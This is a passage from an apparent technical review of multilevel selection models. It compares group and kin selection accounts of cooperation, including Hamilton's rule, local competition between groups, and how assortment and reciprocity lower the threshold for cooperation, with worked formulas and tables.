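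The two kinds of condition can differ widely, as a rough translation into λ shows. Suppose that n = 10 and q = 0.001, and treat each split as an exact copy. Each group then splits about nq = 0.01 times in the time an individual takes to have one offspring. Payoffs affect both levels with the same intensity, so λ is also about 0.01. For θ = 1, the rule b/c > 1 + θ/λ would require a benefit more than 101 times the cost. But that rule assumes groups so large that drift does not matter. An evenly mixed group of ten becomes pure after about 7 units of time, long before its next split. Once cooperators have taken over a group by chance, they no longer lose to defectors inside it.

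### Migration and the extinction of poor groups

Traulsen and Nowak also let an offspring move to another random group with a small probability, here called μ. The condition for large n and m becomes

b/c > 1 + n/m + μ/q.

A group receives roughly μ/q migrants between its founding and its disappearance. Migrants hurt cooperation because a defector that enters an all-cooperator group is more likely to take it over than a cooperator that enters an all-defector group.

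In this model a cooperative group is as likely to disappear as any other. Böttcher and Nagler (2016), in *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction*, instead make the probability that a group disappears inversely proportional to the average fitness of its members. All-cooperator groups then split more often and also disappear less often, each by a factor of about 1 + w(b − c). Their advantage counts twice, and without migration the condition becomes

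b/c > 1 + n/(2m − 3).

For large populations, the smallest ratio of benefit to cost that favours cooperators is about 1 + n/(2m), or 1 + (n/m + μ/q)/2 with migration. The table gives this ratio for n = 10 and m = 20, calculated from the more exact formulas.

| Migrants per group (μ/q) | Random group disappears | Poor groups disappear more often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 2.68 | 1.81 |
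| 3 | 4.95 | 2.91 |

In the running example (b/c = 3) with three migrants per group, selection favours cooperators only if poor groups disappear more often. Böttcher and Nagler checked their formula by simulation with w = 0.1 and q = 0.001 and found close agreement. They conclude that earlier models may have greatly underestimated how easily cooperation evolves. The size of this effect depends on how the chance of disappearing is assumed to fall with fitness. If it fell with the square of fitness, the advantage would count three times instead of twice, and nothing in the model determines which version is realistic.

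### The same condition from relatedness

Kin selection theory starts from a rule that William Hamilton published in 1964. A gene for helping spreads if

relatedness × benefit > cost.

Kin selection depends on relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the helper's gene than a random member of the population. Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a different process. They also doubted that the usual methods of kin selection theory could produce their condition, because those methods rely on evolutionary stability, which does not determine the outcome in finite populations.

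Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, replied with an argument that has three premises:

- Kin selection operates whenever individuals interact with relatives, meaning individuals who share a more recent common ancestor with them than random members of the population do.
- Offspring in Traulsen and Nowak's model usually stay in their parent's group, so the members of a group are relatives.
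- Kin selection theory, applied to the same assumptions, gives exactly the same condition.

They conclude that the two approaches describe one process, and that calling it a separate mechanism "will only bring confusion".

For the third premise they use a method that François Rousset developed for finite populations, which divides a mutant's progress into the same two stages as above. While the mutant's descendants spread inside their first group, only the helper's own loss matters. By the time groups compete, all members of a group descend from one ancestor, so relatedness is 1 and all help goes to carriers of the same gene. Selection favours helping if the gain in the second stage is larger than the loss in the first. In the example with n = 10, m = 20, b = 3 and c = 1, the gain is (m − 1)(b − c) = 38 and the loss is (n − 1)c + b = 12.

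This also explains why the condition does not reduce to b > c when relatedness is 1. The benefit and cost in Hamilton's rule are effects on lifetime reproduction. As Kay, Keller and Lehmann (2020) point out in *The evolution of altruism*, these effects almost never equal the game's payoffs.

Lehmann and colleagues then change the life cycle. All adults now reproduce at the same time and die, groups produce daughter groups in proportion to their members' average fecundity, and a fraction μ of the new adults migrate. Groups no longer have time to become uniform before they compete, so relatedness is below 1. With many groups and little migration it is about

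1 − (n − 1)(1/m + 2μ),

and helping spreads if b/c > 1 + n/m + 2nμ. For n = 10, m = 200 and μ = 0.001, relatedness is 0.94 and the benefit must be 1.07 times the cost. If the number of groups is infinite, the condition becomes (b − c)/c > 2nμ. That is the threshold Fontanari and Serva proved for Kimura's model, where g corresponds to b − c and s to c.

Lehmann and colleagues attribute the success of helping in both life cycles to competition taking place strictly between groups. High relatedness alone is not enough, because if individuals competed with their neighbours for local places, relatives would compete with one another. In populations where all adults die every generation, this competition can completely cancel the benefit of helping.

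Thirteen years later, Kay and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2007 paper, extended the argument to the wider literature. They reviewed the 100 most prominent search results for each of "evolution of cooperation" and "evolution of altruism". Altruism evolved in the models of 89 papers, and 43 of these attributed its evolution to something other than kin selection. Seventeen of the 43, including Traulsen and Nowak's, denied that relatedness played a role. According to the review, the interacting individuals were related in all 43.

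That is good evidence that altruism rarely evolves in models where altruists have no tendency to meet each other. However, Kay and colleagues judged relatedness from each model's description and did not calculate costs and benefits, so the review does not show that Hamilton's rule would predict the outcome of every model.

### Direction and trajectory

In *A simple model of group selection* (2014), Matthijs van Veelen, Shishi Luo and Burton Simon argue that some, but not all, group selection models can be rewritten in terms of inclusive fitness, which is an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of others, weighted by relatedness. Their first reason is that, in their set of models, relatedness would need a different definition for every value of the parameters for the prediction to always be right. Their second is that inclusive fitness cannot give the population's whole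 trajectory, whereas a partial differential equation can.

Luo's equation makes it possible to check what relatedness can and cannot predict. In classic group selection models, as *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024) describes, relatedness corresponds to the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In Luo's equation this is the variance of x among groups divided by x̄(1 − x̄). The equation for the average composition then becomes

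dx̄/dt = x̄(1 − x̄) × [λ × relatedness − (1 − relatedness)].

Cooperation rises whenever relatedness is above 1/(1 + λ). This version of Hamilton's rule gives the correct direction of change at every moment, using the same definition of relatedness for all λ.

But initial relatedness does not predict whether cooperation will last. When groups are spread evenly from no cooperators to all cooperators, relatedness is 0.333, and removing the most cooperative thousandth of groups leaves it at 0.333. For λ = 4, cooperation initially rises if relatedness is above 0.2, so it rises in both cases, but it lasts only when the most cooperative groups are included.

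Measuring relatedness after the population has settled does not help either. In every steady state of Luo's model that contains both types, relatedness is exactly 1/(1 + λ), whatever the share of cooperators. In *Hamilton's Rule in Multi-level Selection Models*, Simon, Fletcher and Doebeli (2012) make the more general point that versions of Hamilton's rule contain only information about the current rate of change, and that at equilibrium they "necessarily become equalities".

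A defender of kin selection can reply that relatedness should be derived from the life cycle instead of being measured again at every moment. This works when selection is weak compared with drift and migration. In Kimura's model, relatedness then settles at about 1/(1 + 2nμ) before selection has changed the population much. Putting this value into the inequality gives the correct threshold, λ > 2nμ. Luo's equation, however, has no drift or migration. Selection changes how much groups differ, so the life cycle does not determine relatedness in advance.

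*Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) finds a similar restriction in finite groups. Its version of Hamilton's rule predicts whether altruism can spread from a single new altruist, but generally not whether the proportion of altruists will rise or fall once they are a noticeable part of the population. Calculating relatedness also requires knowing how altruists are distributed among groups, although this difficulty disappears under weak selection.

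### When group success is not linear

Even the current direction of change can depend on more than relatedness. van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, says that Hamilton's rule always predicts this direction correctly in linear models, where one more cooperator makes the same difference however many there already are. The rule can fail if cooperation helps only when enough others cooperate too.

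For example, suppose defectors have a constant advantage of 1, and groups reproduce at rate 1 if at least 80 per cent of their members cooperate and at rate 0 otherwise. The table compares two populations with λ = 4. The gain is λ times the covariance of x and G(x), and the loss is the average of x(1 − x).

| Starting groups | Cooperators overall | Relatedness | Gain between groups | Loss within groups |
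|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at x = 0.25, half at x = 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 |
| One eighth at 0, three quarters at 0.5, one eighth at 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The two populations have the same relatedness and rules of reproduction, but cooperation falls in one and rises in the other because only one has groups above the 80 per cent mark. Van Veelen's earlier paper *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* attributes such failures partly to the use of a single number, relatedness, to describe population structure, when selection can depend on the whole distribution of group compositions.

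Defenders of a general Hamilton's rule also answer this objection by defining the benefit and cost as regression coefficients, obtained by fitting a straight line to individuals' fitness. In the example, the slope of the best-fitting line through the group reproduction rates is 0 in the first population and 1 in the second. With these slopes as the benefit, the rule gives the right direction in both populations.

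van Veelen, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Inclusive Fitness*, argue that most of the disagreement comes from this choice of definition. If the cost and benefit are regression coefficients, Hamilton's rule always holds for a given linear description. If they are instead the differences in fitness that would result from an individual behaving otherwise, it holds only for some models. The two definitions agree in uncontroversial cases.

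The regression version's generality has serious drawbacks. In the example, the benefit changed from 0 to 1 although the effects of everyone's behaviour stayed the same, and one can calculate it only after finding out how the groups reproduced. Van Veelen and colleagues note that no observation could ever violate a rule defined this way. Allen et al. (2013) go further and call the regression method useless for predicting or interpreting evolution, partly because it cannot distinguish correlation from causation. The method can still correctly summarise a change that has already happened.

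### Equivalent accounts and causes

Much of the dispute becomes clearer if one separates the question of whether calculations based on relatedness and on groups give the same answer from the question of which calculation identifies the cause of cooperation. Both sides often treat these questions together.

Lehmann and colleagues used kin selection methods to obtain Traulsen and Nowak's condition exactly, and critics who accept Hamilton's rule for linear models have little reason to object. Whether these methods work more generally depends on what has to be calculated and under which assumptions. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) describes inclusive fitness as "an alternative accounting method" that gives the same direction of selection when it exists, which requires weak selection and effects that add up.

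Kramer and Meunier add that the usual proof of equivalence does not directly cover two-level models in which a group's fitness is the number of new groups it produces. The proof defines a group's fitness as the average fitness of its members. It uses the Price equation, which divides a change in the average of a trait into parts, much like the identity that Chuang and colleagues applied to their bacteria. One can extend the proof to some of these models by counting descendants. When a group copies itself, each member gains a copy, and when a group disappears, each member's line ends. Lehmann and colleagues count fitness in this way between splits. For a two-level model with drift and isolated groups, *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* says that an equivalent description in terms of relatedness should exist, but that relatedness is hard to define there and not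 particularly helpful.

Equal results leave the question about causes open. If individuals were reshuffled among all of Traulsen and Nowak's groups after every birth, relatedness would vanish, large groups would have nearly the same composition, and defectors would win. If groups instead stayed intact but all split equally often, relatedness would still be 1 when groups split, but defectors would win again because they take over single groups more easily. Cooperation in this model therefore needs both relatedness and differences in the success of groups. The two explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. Relatedness is the natural explanation for why help reaches other cooperators, and competition between groups is the natural explanation for why cooperators gain overall.

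Van Veelen treats kin selection as a process and Hamilton's rule as a prediction about it that may or may not be right. He therefore counts group selection as kin selection if group members resemble each other through common descent, as they do in Traulsen and Nowak's model, but not if, for example, they resemble each other because people with similar norms seek each other out. Kay and colleagues use a broader notion that includes cultural relatedness, so they count many models of imitation as kin selection too. This part of the disagreement is mostly about words, but the limits on predicting trajectories and nonlinear effects remain under either definition.

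### Measuring selection at two levels

In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues found 280 empirical studies of multilevel selection published up to 2024, of which 180 were laboratory experiments and 100 were field studies. They count these studies as support for multilevel selection because the researchers explicitly measured selection at different levels, whether or not selection between groups was the stronger force or favoured cooperation.

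The most direct comparisons come from contextual analysis, which regresses each individual's fitness on both an individual trait and a group trait, such as its own size and the average size of its neighbours. The two coefficients measure how strongly fitness depends on each trait. Marín and colleagues collected coefficients from 19 field studies of organisms ranging from plants and water striders to chipmunks and humans. Selection at the two levels acted in the same direction in some studies and in opposite directions in others. The group coefficient was larger in some studies and the individual coefficient in several others. The reviewers decline to generalise, and they expect studies that find no selection between groups to be less likely to be published.

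The evidence for kin selection also has gaps. Kramer and Meunier report that observations of many kinds of organism confirm the predicted link between social behaviour and relatedness, but that researchers have given less attention to costs and benefits, which matter just as much.

Other researchers use the Price equation. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) writes total selection on a trait as

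covariance of group fitness and group trait + average covariance of individual fitness and individual trait within groups,

and calculates both parts at every time interval, for behaviours such as harvesting and monitoring. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* applies the Price equation to bacteria.

Neither method measures λ directly. In Luo's model, the two parts of the Price equation are the two terms in the equation for the average composition. Both depend on how the groups currently differ, and in any steady state they cancel, whatever the value of λ.

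Contextual analysis gives different numbers for the same population. In a group of composition x, cooperators grow at rate −(1 − x) + λ(x − x̄) and defectors at rate x + λ(x − x̄). An individual's own type therefore has a coefficient of −1, and the composition of its group has a coefficient of 1 + λ. The table shows the results of both methods for groups spread evenly over all compositions.

| λ | Price equation: between groups | Price equation: within groups | Contextual analysis: own type | Contextual analysis: group composition |
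|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −1 | 5 |

At λ = 0, contextual analysis finds a positive group effect although no group outcompetes another. This effect arises because members of a group with many cooperators lose fewer places to defectors. A large group coefficient in a field study therefore does not necessarily indicate competition between groups.

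One could recover λ by dividing each part of the Price equation by the variance on which it acts. For λ = 4, the between-group part of 0.33 divided by the variance among groups, 0.083, gives 4, while the within-group part of 0.17 divided by the average of x(1 − x), also 0.17, gives 1. The ratio of these two results is λ. This works only if there are two types, defectors have a constant advantage and group success is linear in x. Most of the field studies in the contextual analysis measured how individual reproduction depends on continuous traits such as size and did not count how often whole groups reproduce. Even if λ is known exactly, the tail exponent θ is also needed to determine whether cooperation can persist in Luo's model.

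## Pairwise and local competition between groups

In Luo's and Cooney's models, a group copies itself at a rate that depends only on its own composition, and the copy replaces a random group anywhere in the population. Many real groups instead compete by fighting, usually with neighbours, and the outcome of a fight depends on both groups. Most of the earlier results appear to hold when groups compete in pairs, but competition between neighbours can make cooperation much harder to sustain.

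### Contests between two groups

In *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, Konstantinos Alexiou and Daniel Cooney let each group enter contests at rate Λ against random opponents. A group of composition x beats one of composition y with probability ρ(x, y), and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. There are no draws, so ρ(y, x) = 1 − ρ(x, y). For infinitely many, infinitely large groups, the density of compositions follows

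∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x)π(x)f] + λf(x)[2∫₀¹ ρ(x, u)f(u) du − 1].

The transport term is the same as before. The integral is the probability that a group of composition x beats a random opponent, so the last bracket is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Here λ = Λ/w_I measures only how frequent contests are, because ρ already includes the effect of payoffs on group success. Cooney derived the equation informally in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024), which applies it to groups that punish defectors.

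Some pairwise contests leave the mathematics unchanged. Boyd and colleagues used the rule ρ(x, y) = ½ + ½(x − y) in simulations of cultural evolution. With this rule, the last bracket becomes x − x̄, and if defectors have a constant advantage of 1, the result is Luo's equation. Cooney and Mori's theorems cover this rule and all others in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between a smooth function of x and the same function of y.

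Their theorems do not cover a Fermi rule for contests between groups,

ρ(x, y) = ½ + ½ tanh(s[G(x) − G(y)]),

where s is now the sensitivity of contests to payoff differences. Once a group is almost certain to win, a higher payoff hardly helps. In the running donation game (b = 3, c = 1), an all-cooperator group earns 2 more than an all-defector group and beats it 88 per cent of the time if s = 0.5.

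### The threshold for contests

Cooney and Mori's proof removed the replacement term from the equation, so that each group multiplied at its own rate. This step does not help with pairwise competition, because a group's success depends on which opponents it meets. Alexiou and Cooney therefore prove less about long-run behavior.

They prove that the lower and upper tail exponents near x = 1 stay constant. In time t, contests can raise or lower the share of any kind of group by at most a factor of e^(λt). Because this factor doesn't depend on the distance from x = 1, it cannot change the exponents.

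They also prove that defectors take over if

λ < θπ(1)/D,

where D is the largest value of ρ(x, y) − ρ(y, x), the winner's edge in the most one-sided contest possible. Selection within groups removes groups near x = 1 at rate θπ(1), and contests cannot increase the share of any kind of group faster than at rate λD.

Since D is at most 1, defectors take over under every victory rule if λ is below θπ(1). In the donation game π(1) is c, so defectors take over when λ is below θc, however large the benefit. In the original model, a large enough benefit could sustain cooperation at any positive λ. The difference arises because a group can at most win all its contests, which limits the advantage it can gain from a larger benefit.

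The exact threshold is a conjecture:

λ* = θπ(1)/[ρ(1, 0) − ρ(0, 1)].

The earlier growth argument gives this result when nearly all opponents are all-defector groups. With the Fermi rule, the denominator is tanh(s[G(1) − G(0)]). In the running example with θ = 1 and s = 1, the threshold is 1/tanh 2 ≈ 1.04.

| Sensitivity s | Chance that an all-cooperator group beats an all-defector group | λ* for θ = 1 |
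|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 5.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| No upper limit | approaches 1 | approaches 1 |

For small s the threshold is close to 0.5/s, which is the original model's threshold with s in place of w_G. For large s it levels off at 1.

In the donation game, the contest between all-cooperator and all-defector groups is the most one-sided, so the theorem proves that defectors take over below λ*. Only the survival of cooperators above λ* is unproved. More remains unproved in games where mixed groups do best. In Cooney's solvable game with γ = 1.5, groups with 75 per cent cooperators earn the most and have the largest advantage over all-defector groups. With s = 1 and θ = 1, the theorem proves that defectors take over for λ below 3.92, while the conjectured threshold is 2/tanh 0.5, or 4.33.

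### The payoff ceiling and the Stag Hunt

As in the original model, the balance near x = 1 determines how well the population does in any steady state with cooperators. The average probability that a group from the population beats an all-cooperator group must be

½ − θπ(1)/(2λ).

As λ grows, this approaches one half, so even with very frequent contests the population can at best match all-cooperator groups. This is the payoff ceiling measured in victories instead of payoffs. However, Alexiou and Cooney have not proved that such steady states exist or that populations approach them.

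Their simulations suggest that both are true. With the Fermi rule, s = 1, and an initially even spread, cooperation in the game with γ = 1.5 first survives near the conjectured threshold, and the measured success against all-cooperator groups closely follows the formula. When λ is large, the population gathers at 50 per cent cooperators instead of the best composition, as in the original model.

They found the same pattern in a Hawk–Dove game with T = 3.5, R = 2.5, S = 2 and P = 1, in which selection within groups leads to 50 per cent cooperators. In the conjectured threshold formula for this game, a group at x_eq replaces the all-defector group, which gives λ* = 4.08. Above this value, the share of cooperators rises from 50 towards 75 per cent, although groups with 87.5 per cent cooperators would earn the most. The ceiling seems to hold in both games, but all the simulations start from the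 even spread, so they test the formulas only for θ = 1.

A full proof shows that cooperators take over in Stag Hunt games at any positive λ if a positive share of groups starts above x_eq, as in the original model. The proof requires a smooth victory rule that favours groups above some high level of cooperation over those below it. It adapts Cooney's earlier proof, which tracked the share of highly cooperative groups.

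Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed this outcome in 1990 for groups that settle into one of their stable states before competing. Alexiou and Cooney show that it also holds when both processes happen at once, but it can take even longer than in the original model. With R = 2, P = 0, s = 1, λ = 0.01 and equal numbers of both pure groups, all-cooperator groups need about 480 units of time to reach 99 per cent, compared with 230 in the original.

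### Competition with similar neighbours

In all these contests, opponents come from the whole population. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, a cooperative group may gain little from its strength, because its neighbours are often cooperative too. Wilson and Taylor described the same problem in 1992 for individuals who compete with neighbouring relatives.

Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, show that it also affects groups. In their model, m groups of n individuals form a ring, and each step consists of one of three events:

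- With probability p, an individual reproduces in a random group, and its offspring replaces a random member. Cooperators have fitness 1 − wc and defectors 1.
- With probability q, a group copies itself. Its chance of being the one to do so is proportional to 1 + wb times its share of cooperators.
- With the remaining probability μ, two individuals from neighbouring groups trade places.

Here b is the advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group, unlike in the donation game, where it is the benefit given to one partner. The model has two versions, which differ only in how the group that dies is chosen. Under local competition, the copy replaces one of the two groups next to its parent. Under global competition, a random group anywhere on the ring dies, the copy settles next to its parent, and the groups in between move over by one place. In both versions, the copy replaces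 its own parent with probability 1/m. Similar groups end up side by side in both versions because surviving parents have their copies next to them.

Suppose that 10 adjacent groups in a ring of 50 consist only of cooperators and the rest only of defectors. Under local competition, the number of cooperative groups grows only when a group at either end of their block replaces its outer neighbour. With weak selection, this happens in about 2 per cent of group births. Under global competition, any of the 10 can replace any of the other 40, which happens in 16 per cent of group births. Selection between groups therefore works about eight times as fast when competition is global, while defectors spread inside mixed groups at the same speed under either kind of competition.

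Akdeniz and van Veelen calculate when weak selection favours cooperators, meaning that a single cooperator takes over with a probability above the neutral 1/(nm). Let r₀ be the relatedness between an individual and a random member of its own group, itself included, and r₁ the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. The conditions are

global competition: b/c > (p/q) × (1 − r₀)/(n r₀)

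local competition: b/c > (p/q) × [m/(m − 1)] × (1 − r₀)/[n(r₀ − r₁)].

The term −r₁ represents the cancellation effect, in which a copy of a cooperative group helps cooperators less when the group it replaces is also cooperative. Local competition has the one advantage of slightly higher relatedness within groups, but Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that its threshold is always higher if there are more than three groups.

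The table gives the thresholds for groups of ten when a tenth of all events are migrations. The probabilities p and q are chosen so that an individual is as likely to die through an individual birth as through a group birth.

| Number of groups | b/c needed under local competition | b/c needed under global competition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.91 | 2.01 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 1.79 | 0.06 |
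| No upper limit | approaches 1.77 | approaches 0 |

The ratio can be below 1 because each group birth copies all ten members at once. With very many groups, relatedness within groups approaches 1 in both versions, which removes the threshold under global competition. Under local competition, relatedness between neighbouring groups also approaches 1, so the benefit must still be 1.77 times the cost.

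These formulas assume very weak selection, but simulations with stronger selection show a similar gap. In one case with local competition, there were 50 groups of 20 and the selection intensity w was 0.5. The simulated threshold was about 4.5, based on a million runs for each value of b tested, while the weak-selection formula gives 4.0.

Akdeniz and van Veelen explain in the Supporting Information for their paper why the gap between local and global competition disappears when migration is extremely rare or extremely common. If migration is very rare, nearly all groups consist of a single type. Cooperative groups still take longer to win under local competition, but the delay no longer matters because defectors have almost no mixed groups in which to spread. If migration is very common, neighbouring groups are no more alike than distant ones.

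The cancellation effect is a problem for field studies that estimate how large a group benefit must be for cooperation to evolve. These studies usually measure how much groups differ genetically and implicitly assume global competition. If competition is partly local, they make conditions look too favourable to cooperation. Correcting the estimates would require measuring how local competition is, which is hard. Statistical models that wrongly assume global competition also misestimate the benefits themselves, because their estimates include part of the cancellation effect.

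### Groups that split at random

In Luo's model and that of Akdeniz and van Veelen, groups make exact copies of themselves. In models that Burton Simon and colleagues have developed since 2010, groups instead change in size, split and die out, at rates that can depend on the state of the whole population. Simon and Nielsen solve the equations for such processes numerically and animate the results in *Numerical solutions and animations of group selection dynamics*.

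Random splitting creates differences between groups. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026) control how random the splitting is with a parameter that equals 1 when individuals in effect flip a coin to choose one of the two new groups. If a group of 50 cooperators and 50 defectors splits this way, the share of cooperators in each new group typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points. A parameter of 2 roughly doubles this difference. Both in this study and in their earlier work without spatial structure, greater randomness led to more cooperation because selection between groups had larger differences to act on.

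### Groups that play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other

In the models described so far, cooperation always makes a group a stronger competitor. Ispolatov and colleagues instead let groups play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Each individual has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. An individual with level x whose partner has level y receives By − Cx, where B is 2.5 and C is 1 in most simulations. Groups play the same game using the average level of their members, so a cooperative group lowers its own payoff to raise the payoffs of other groups.

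If every group plays against all the others, cooperation cannot succeed, because selection between groups favours defection, just as selection within groups does. All groups receive practically the same benefit, B times the population's average level of cooperation, so the least cooperative group has the highest payoff because its cost is lowest. For example, when B = 2.5 and the average is 0.5, a group at 0.8 has a payoff of 1.25 − 0.8 = 0.45, while a group at 0.2 has a payoff of 1.25 − 0.2 = 1.05.

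This changes when groups form a ring and play only against their two neighbours. Suppose that a long block of groups at 0.8 borders on a long block of groups at 0.2:

| Position of the group | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Inside the cooperative block | 1.2 |
| Cooperative, at the border | 0.45 |
| Uncooperative, at the border | 1.05 |
| Inside the uncooperative block | 0.3 |

Cooperative groups do best inside their block and worse at its border. Whether this helps them depends on how groups replace each other. In each update, either one group from the whole population splits and then one of its neighbours dies, or the first group dies and then a neighbour splits. Payoffs can affect either step, and capital letters in the names of the rules mark the steps they affect.

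| Rule | First step, in the whole population | Second step, among neighbours | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bd | A group with a high payoff splits | A random neighbour dies | Disappears |
| BD | A group with a high payoff splits | The neighbour with the lower payoff dies | Can persist |
| DB | A group with a low payoff dies | The neighbour with the higher payoff splits | Can persist |
| Db | A group with a low payoff dies | A random neighbour splits | Disappears |

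In the example with two blocks, groups inside the cooperative block split most often under Bd, but they replace other cooperative groups (the cancellation effect). At the border, the uncooperative group earns more than the cooperative one and therefore splits more often, so the cooperative block shrinks.

Under BD, when a group splits, one of its halves replaces the neighbour that earns less. The cooperative group at the border has a cooperative neighbour that earns 1.2 and an uncooperative one that earns 1.05, so it replaces the uncooperative one. The uncooperative group at the border also replaces its uncooperative neighbour, which earns 0.3, because its cooperative neighbour earns 0.45. The border can therefore move only in favour of cooperation. For two uniform blocks, this holds whenever B is more than twice C. Under DB, the same comparison determines which neighbour fills an empty place,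 with the same result.

The simulations used 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals. Selection within groups constantly reduced cooperation, but under BD and DB cooperation persisted over a range of strengths of this selection. Under Bd, cooperation disappeared even without selection within groups, and it disappeared faster when the first step favoured groups with high payoffs more strongly.

Selection in the first step is not necessary for cooperation. Under DB, cooperation was always highest when the group that died was chosen at random. Under BD, a random choice was best when selection within groups was weak or groups split very randomly, but otherwise a moderate preference for groups with high payoffs worked better. BD generally led to somewhat more cooperation than DB.

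The results do not depend on arranging the groups in a ring. With B = 4.5 on a 50 by 50 grid of groups, each with four neighbours, average cooperation under BD settled at 0.59, or at 0.51 when selection within groups was twice as strong.

Local competition harms cooperation in Akdeniz and van Veelen's model but is essential to it in the model of Ispolatov and colleagues. In the first model, cooperative groups reproduce faster wherever they are, and competition with similar neighbours cancels part of this advantage. In the second, a cooperative group has no advantage of its own and does well only if its neighbours are cooperative.

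### Simulated territories

Agner Fog's *Simulation of group selection models* (2026) questions whether any such mechanism is strong enough in nature. Fog simulated eight kinds of group selection, including ones where groups with few altruists die out more often, groups with many altruists send out more migrants, or groups exclude outsiders. For each kind, Fog varied the parameters to map where altruists take over, where egoists do, and where both coexist.

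Fog's *Computer simulation of biological evolution in structured populations* includes a new model in which groups compete locally. Each group has a territory and can conquer land from its neighbours. Altruists fight for their group and egoists do not, so groups with more altruists tend to win. A larger territory feeds more members, and a group whose territory becomes too large splits in two. The two new groups can, by chance, contain different shares of altruists.

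Fog finds that group selection overrides selection within groups only under very restrictive conditions. Some species meet them, including some parasites and social insects such as ants, but humans and most other group-living animals probably never did. The territorial model is more favourable to altruism than the older models of isolated groups, but Fog still had to choose unrealistic parameters to demonstrate altruists winning. This conclusion applies only to genetic evolution, and Fog thinks that human altruism also required cultural mechanisms such as norms, rewards and punishment.

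Fog also criticises Moran models for making unrealistic assumptions to suit particular mathematical methods. Constant group sizes and exact copies are such assumptions. But a threshold such as λ* is the strength that selection between groups would need to have, not an estimate of its strength in any species. Fog's negative conclusion about humans likewise depends on which migration rates, group sizes and extinction rates were realistic for early human groups, and a simulation cannot determine these.

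## How assortment, reciprocity and punishment shift the threshold

In most of the models so far, group members meet at random and cooperators help everyone they meet. In real groups, individuals may interact mostly with their own type, refuse to help known defectors, or punish them. These behaviours can favour cooperators even in a single group if they are strong enough. Much weaker versions can succeed when there is also selection between groups, because the coexistence threshold λ* is proportional to π(1), the defector's advantage in a group of cooperators, and most of these behaviours reduce π(1).

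### Assortment

Suppose that an individual plays the donation game with a member of its own type with probability a, and otherwise with a random member of its group. In a large group with a fraction x of cooperators, the average payoffs are

cooperator: ab + (1 − a)bx − c

defector: (1 − a)bx.

The defector's advantage is therefore c − ab at every composition, instead of c. The group's average payoff is still (b − c)x, because assortment changes who receives help but not how much help cooperators give. The threshold becomes

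λ* = θ(c − ab)/(b − c).

In the running example (b = 3, c = 1, θ = 1), assortment of 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. The threshold falls to zero when assortment reaches a = c/b, or one third. Above that level, cooperators outbreed defectors in every mixed group, as in the Prisoners' Delight.

*Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* rearranges the condition into a rule for the ratio of benefit to cost:

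b/c > 1 + (1 − a)θ/(λ + aθ).

Assortment and selection between groups reinforce each other. When a = 0.2, λ = 0.3 and θ = 1, cooperation requires b/c to be above 5 with assortment alone, above 4.33 with selection between groups alone, and above only 2.6 with both. In the running example, where b/c is 3, neither can sustain cooperation alone, but together they keep a third of the population cooperating.

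This kind of assortment changes only the choice of partners within groups and leaves the groups as they are. It therefore differs from the relatedness discussed earlier, which came from differences between groups.

### Indirect and direct reciprocity

Under indirect reciprocity, individuals respond to each other's reputations. In the version that Cooney takes from Nowak and Sigmund, a cooperator recognises a defector with probability q and then refuses to help it. Against a defector, a cooperator therefore loses (1 − q)c on average, and the defector gains (1 − q)b. The defector's advantage is

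π(x) = (1 − q)c − q(b − c)x,

which falls from (1 − q)c in a group of defectors to c − qb in a group of cooperators. All-cooperator groups still earn b − c, since they contain no one to refuse. The threshold is θ(c − qb)/(b − c), exactly as for assortment with q in place of a.

The two mechanisms differ once they are strong enough to remove the threshold. Under indirect reciprocity, a lone cooperator among defectors still loses (1 − q)c per encounter because it has no one to cooperate with. When q exceeds c/b, the game therefore becomes a Stag Hunt, in which all-cooperator and all-defector groups are both stable. In the running example with q = 0.5, groups that start with more than half cooperators become fully cooperative, and those that start with fewer lose them all. Any selection between groups then lets cooperators take over, provided some groups start above one half.

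Direct reciprocity requires repeated encounters between the same two individuals. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, so that an encounter lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Cooperators play tit-for-tat, which means that they cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. A defector can therefore exploit a cooperator only once, while two cooperators help each other in every round. This gives

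π(1) = b − (b − c)/(1 − δ) = (c − δb)/(1 − δ), and G(1) = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

The factor 1/(1 − δ) cancels in the threshold, which is θ(c − δb)/(b − c). *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* explains that the payoffs per round are identical to those under indirect reciprocity with q = δ, so the long-run behaviour is the same.

### Other-regarding preferences

Individuals may also care about their partners' payoffs. Suppose that selection within groups acts on a weighted average, with weight 1/(1 + F) on an individual's own payoff and F/(1 + F) on its partner's, where F is between 0 and 1. In the donation game, the defector's advantage becomes (c − Fb)/(1 + F) at every composition. Groups still compete according to average payoff, which does not change because every partner's payoff is also someone's own. The threshold is

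λ* = θ(c − Fb)/[(1 + F)(b − c)].

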